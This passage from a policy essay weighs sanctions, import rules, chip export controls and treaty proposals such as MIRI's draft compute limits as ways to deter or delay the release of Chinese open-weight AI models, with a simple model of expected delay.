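Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Normally each country would rather leave others to bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a country that kept buying from the violator could lose its own certificate. But if a large market left the scheme, others might follow and this stronger version could collapse.

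An import rule could prohibit businesses from selling products built on an uncertified open-weight model, which would reduce the developer's gain from publishing. Customs officers cannot stop a download, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. But business demand is substantial. Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, relays a July 2026 Nikkei Asia report that Chinese models had made up at least 30 percent of weekly enterprise use since February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The rule would do little about criminals, who can use the weights without selling anything.

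*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a narrower Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. This would pressure countries that depend on imported chips, but China increasingly makes its own.

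MIRI's draft treaty goes much further because it aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The largest Chinese models took about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit, so laboratories would have no new frontier model to publish. The treaty would also limit further training of existing models, including those whose weights are already public, to 10²³ operations.

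To make those limits enforceable, the draft would cap clusters outside monitored sites at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of full speed, a cluster that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about six months to reach the lower limit for existing models. Removing an open model's refusals takes far less computing than even that lower limit. The draft is therefore much better suited to stopping new models than to controlling what people do with existing ones.

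Trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans are only the first steps in MIRI's plan. If they failed, members could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres as a last resort. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the agreement and could call for sanctions only by consensus, so either country could block a call for sanctions against itself. This makes the plan far more useful against other countries than against these two, which have the strongest laboratories.

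Evidence from other treaties supports the general idea of attaching economic consequences. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) concluded in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* that the exceptions to this failure were trade and financial agreements and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. However, governments may accept strict enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, so enforcement itself may account for only part of the apparent benefit.

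All three proposals depend on governments agreeing first. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. Enforcement through trade could keep a small country compliant once the major economies agreed, but it would not by itself get the United States and China to agree.

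### Do higher stakes make the past irrelevant?

Someone could object that nothing in the historical record resembles advanced AI. If leaders believed that a release could cause a catastrophe, they might accept costs that no earlier sender accepted, and the target might give in more easily.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if political leaders widely understood how dangerous the race to superintelligence was, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. Rational governments would then have little need for other penalties.

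This could be right where both sides believe in the same danger, but then the target has its own reason to hold back, and sanctions play only a small part. The difficult case is when Washington sees a catastrophic risk and Beijing sees an attempt to protect American companies. Higher stakes would then make Washington more determined, and could do the same to Beijing, since a technology that important would be harder to give up.

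Governments regarded nuclear weapons as a grave threat, yet sanctions stopped only three of 22 weapons programmes that were already under way. Fear of sanctions was more effective at keeping countries from starting programmes, mostly countries that depended on the United States. AI may prove different, but anyone who argues that high stakes will improve the odds has to explain why the target would see those stakes as the sender does.

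### Is delay worth buying?

Another objection is that a sender doesn't need to stop a release permanently, because even a few extra months would help defenders.

How much time a threat buys depends on who publishes next. Suppose four laboratories under threat would publish equally capable weights now and after two, five and nine months. A fifth, beyond the sender's reach, will publish after fourteen months whatever happens. If each threatened laboratory independently holds back with probability q, the expected delay in months is

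2q + 3q² + 4q³ + 5q⁴

At q = 0.2, which is within the range for a single Chinese firm, the threats delay release by an average of about 17 days, compared with more than five months at q = 0.7. The delay rises steeply with q because stopping the first laboratory achieves little if the second publishes soon afterwards.

Agreements between governments could provide more time, but not an unlimited amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere. These estimates are about developing advanced AI rather than publishing weights, and they date from 2025, before Chinese open models came so close to the frontier.

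A threat that delays a release by 17 days could still be worthwhile if it carried almost no risk, but Washington could lose access to Chinese rare earths by making it. The threat also weakens once it is carried out, because a laboratory already under sanctions has less to lose by publishing its next model. Limits on computing power are a more direct way to delay a release, because they can slow a laboratory down without its consent, though they also encourage it to switch to Chinese chips.

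The value of any delay also depends on what defenders do with it. Governments would get a lasting benefit if they used the extra months to fix hospital and power-grid software, but otherwise they would face the same attacks slightly later. In Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the outlet's technology editor argues that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen their own defences instead. Stronger defences would be useful whether or not a sanctions threat succeeded, and they would also protect against models from laboratories that sanctions couldn't reach.
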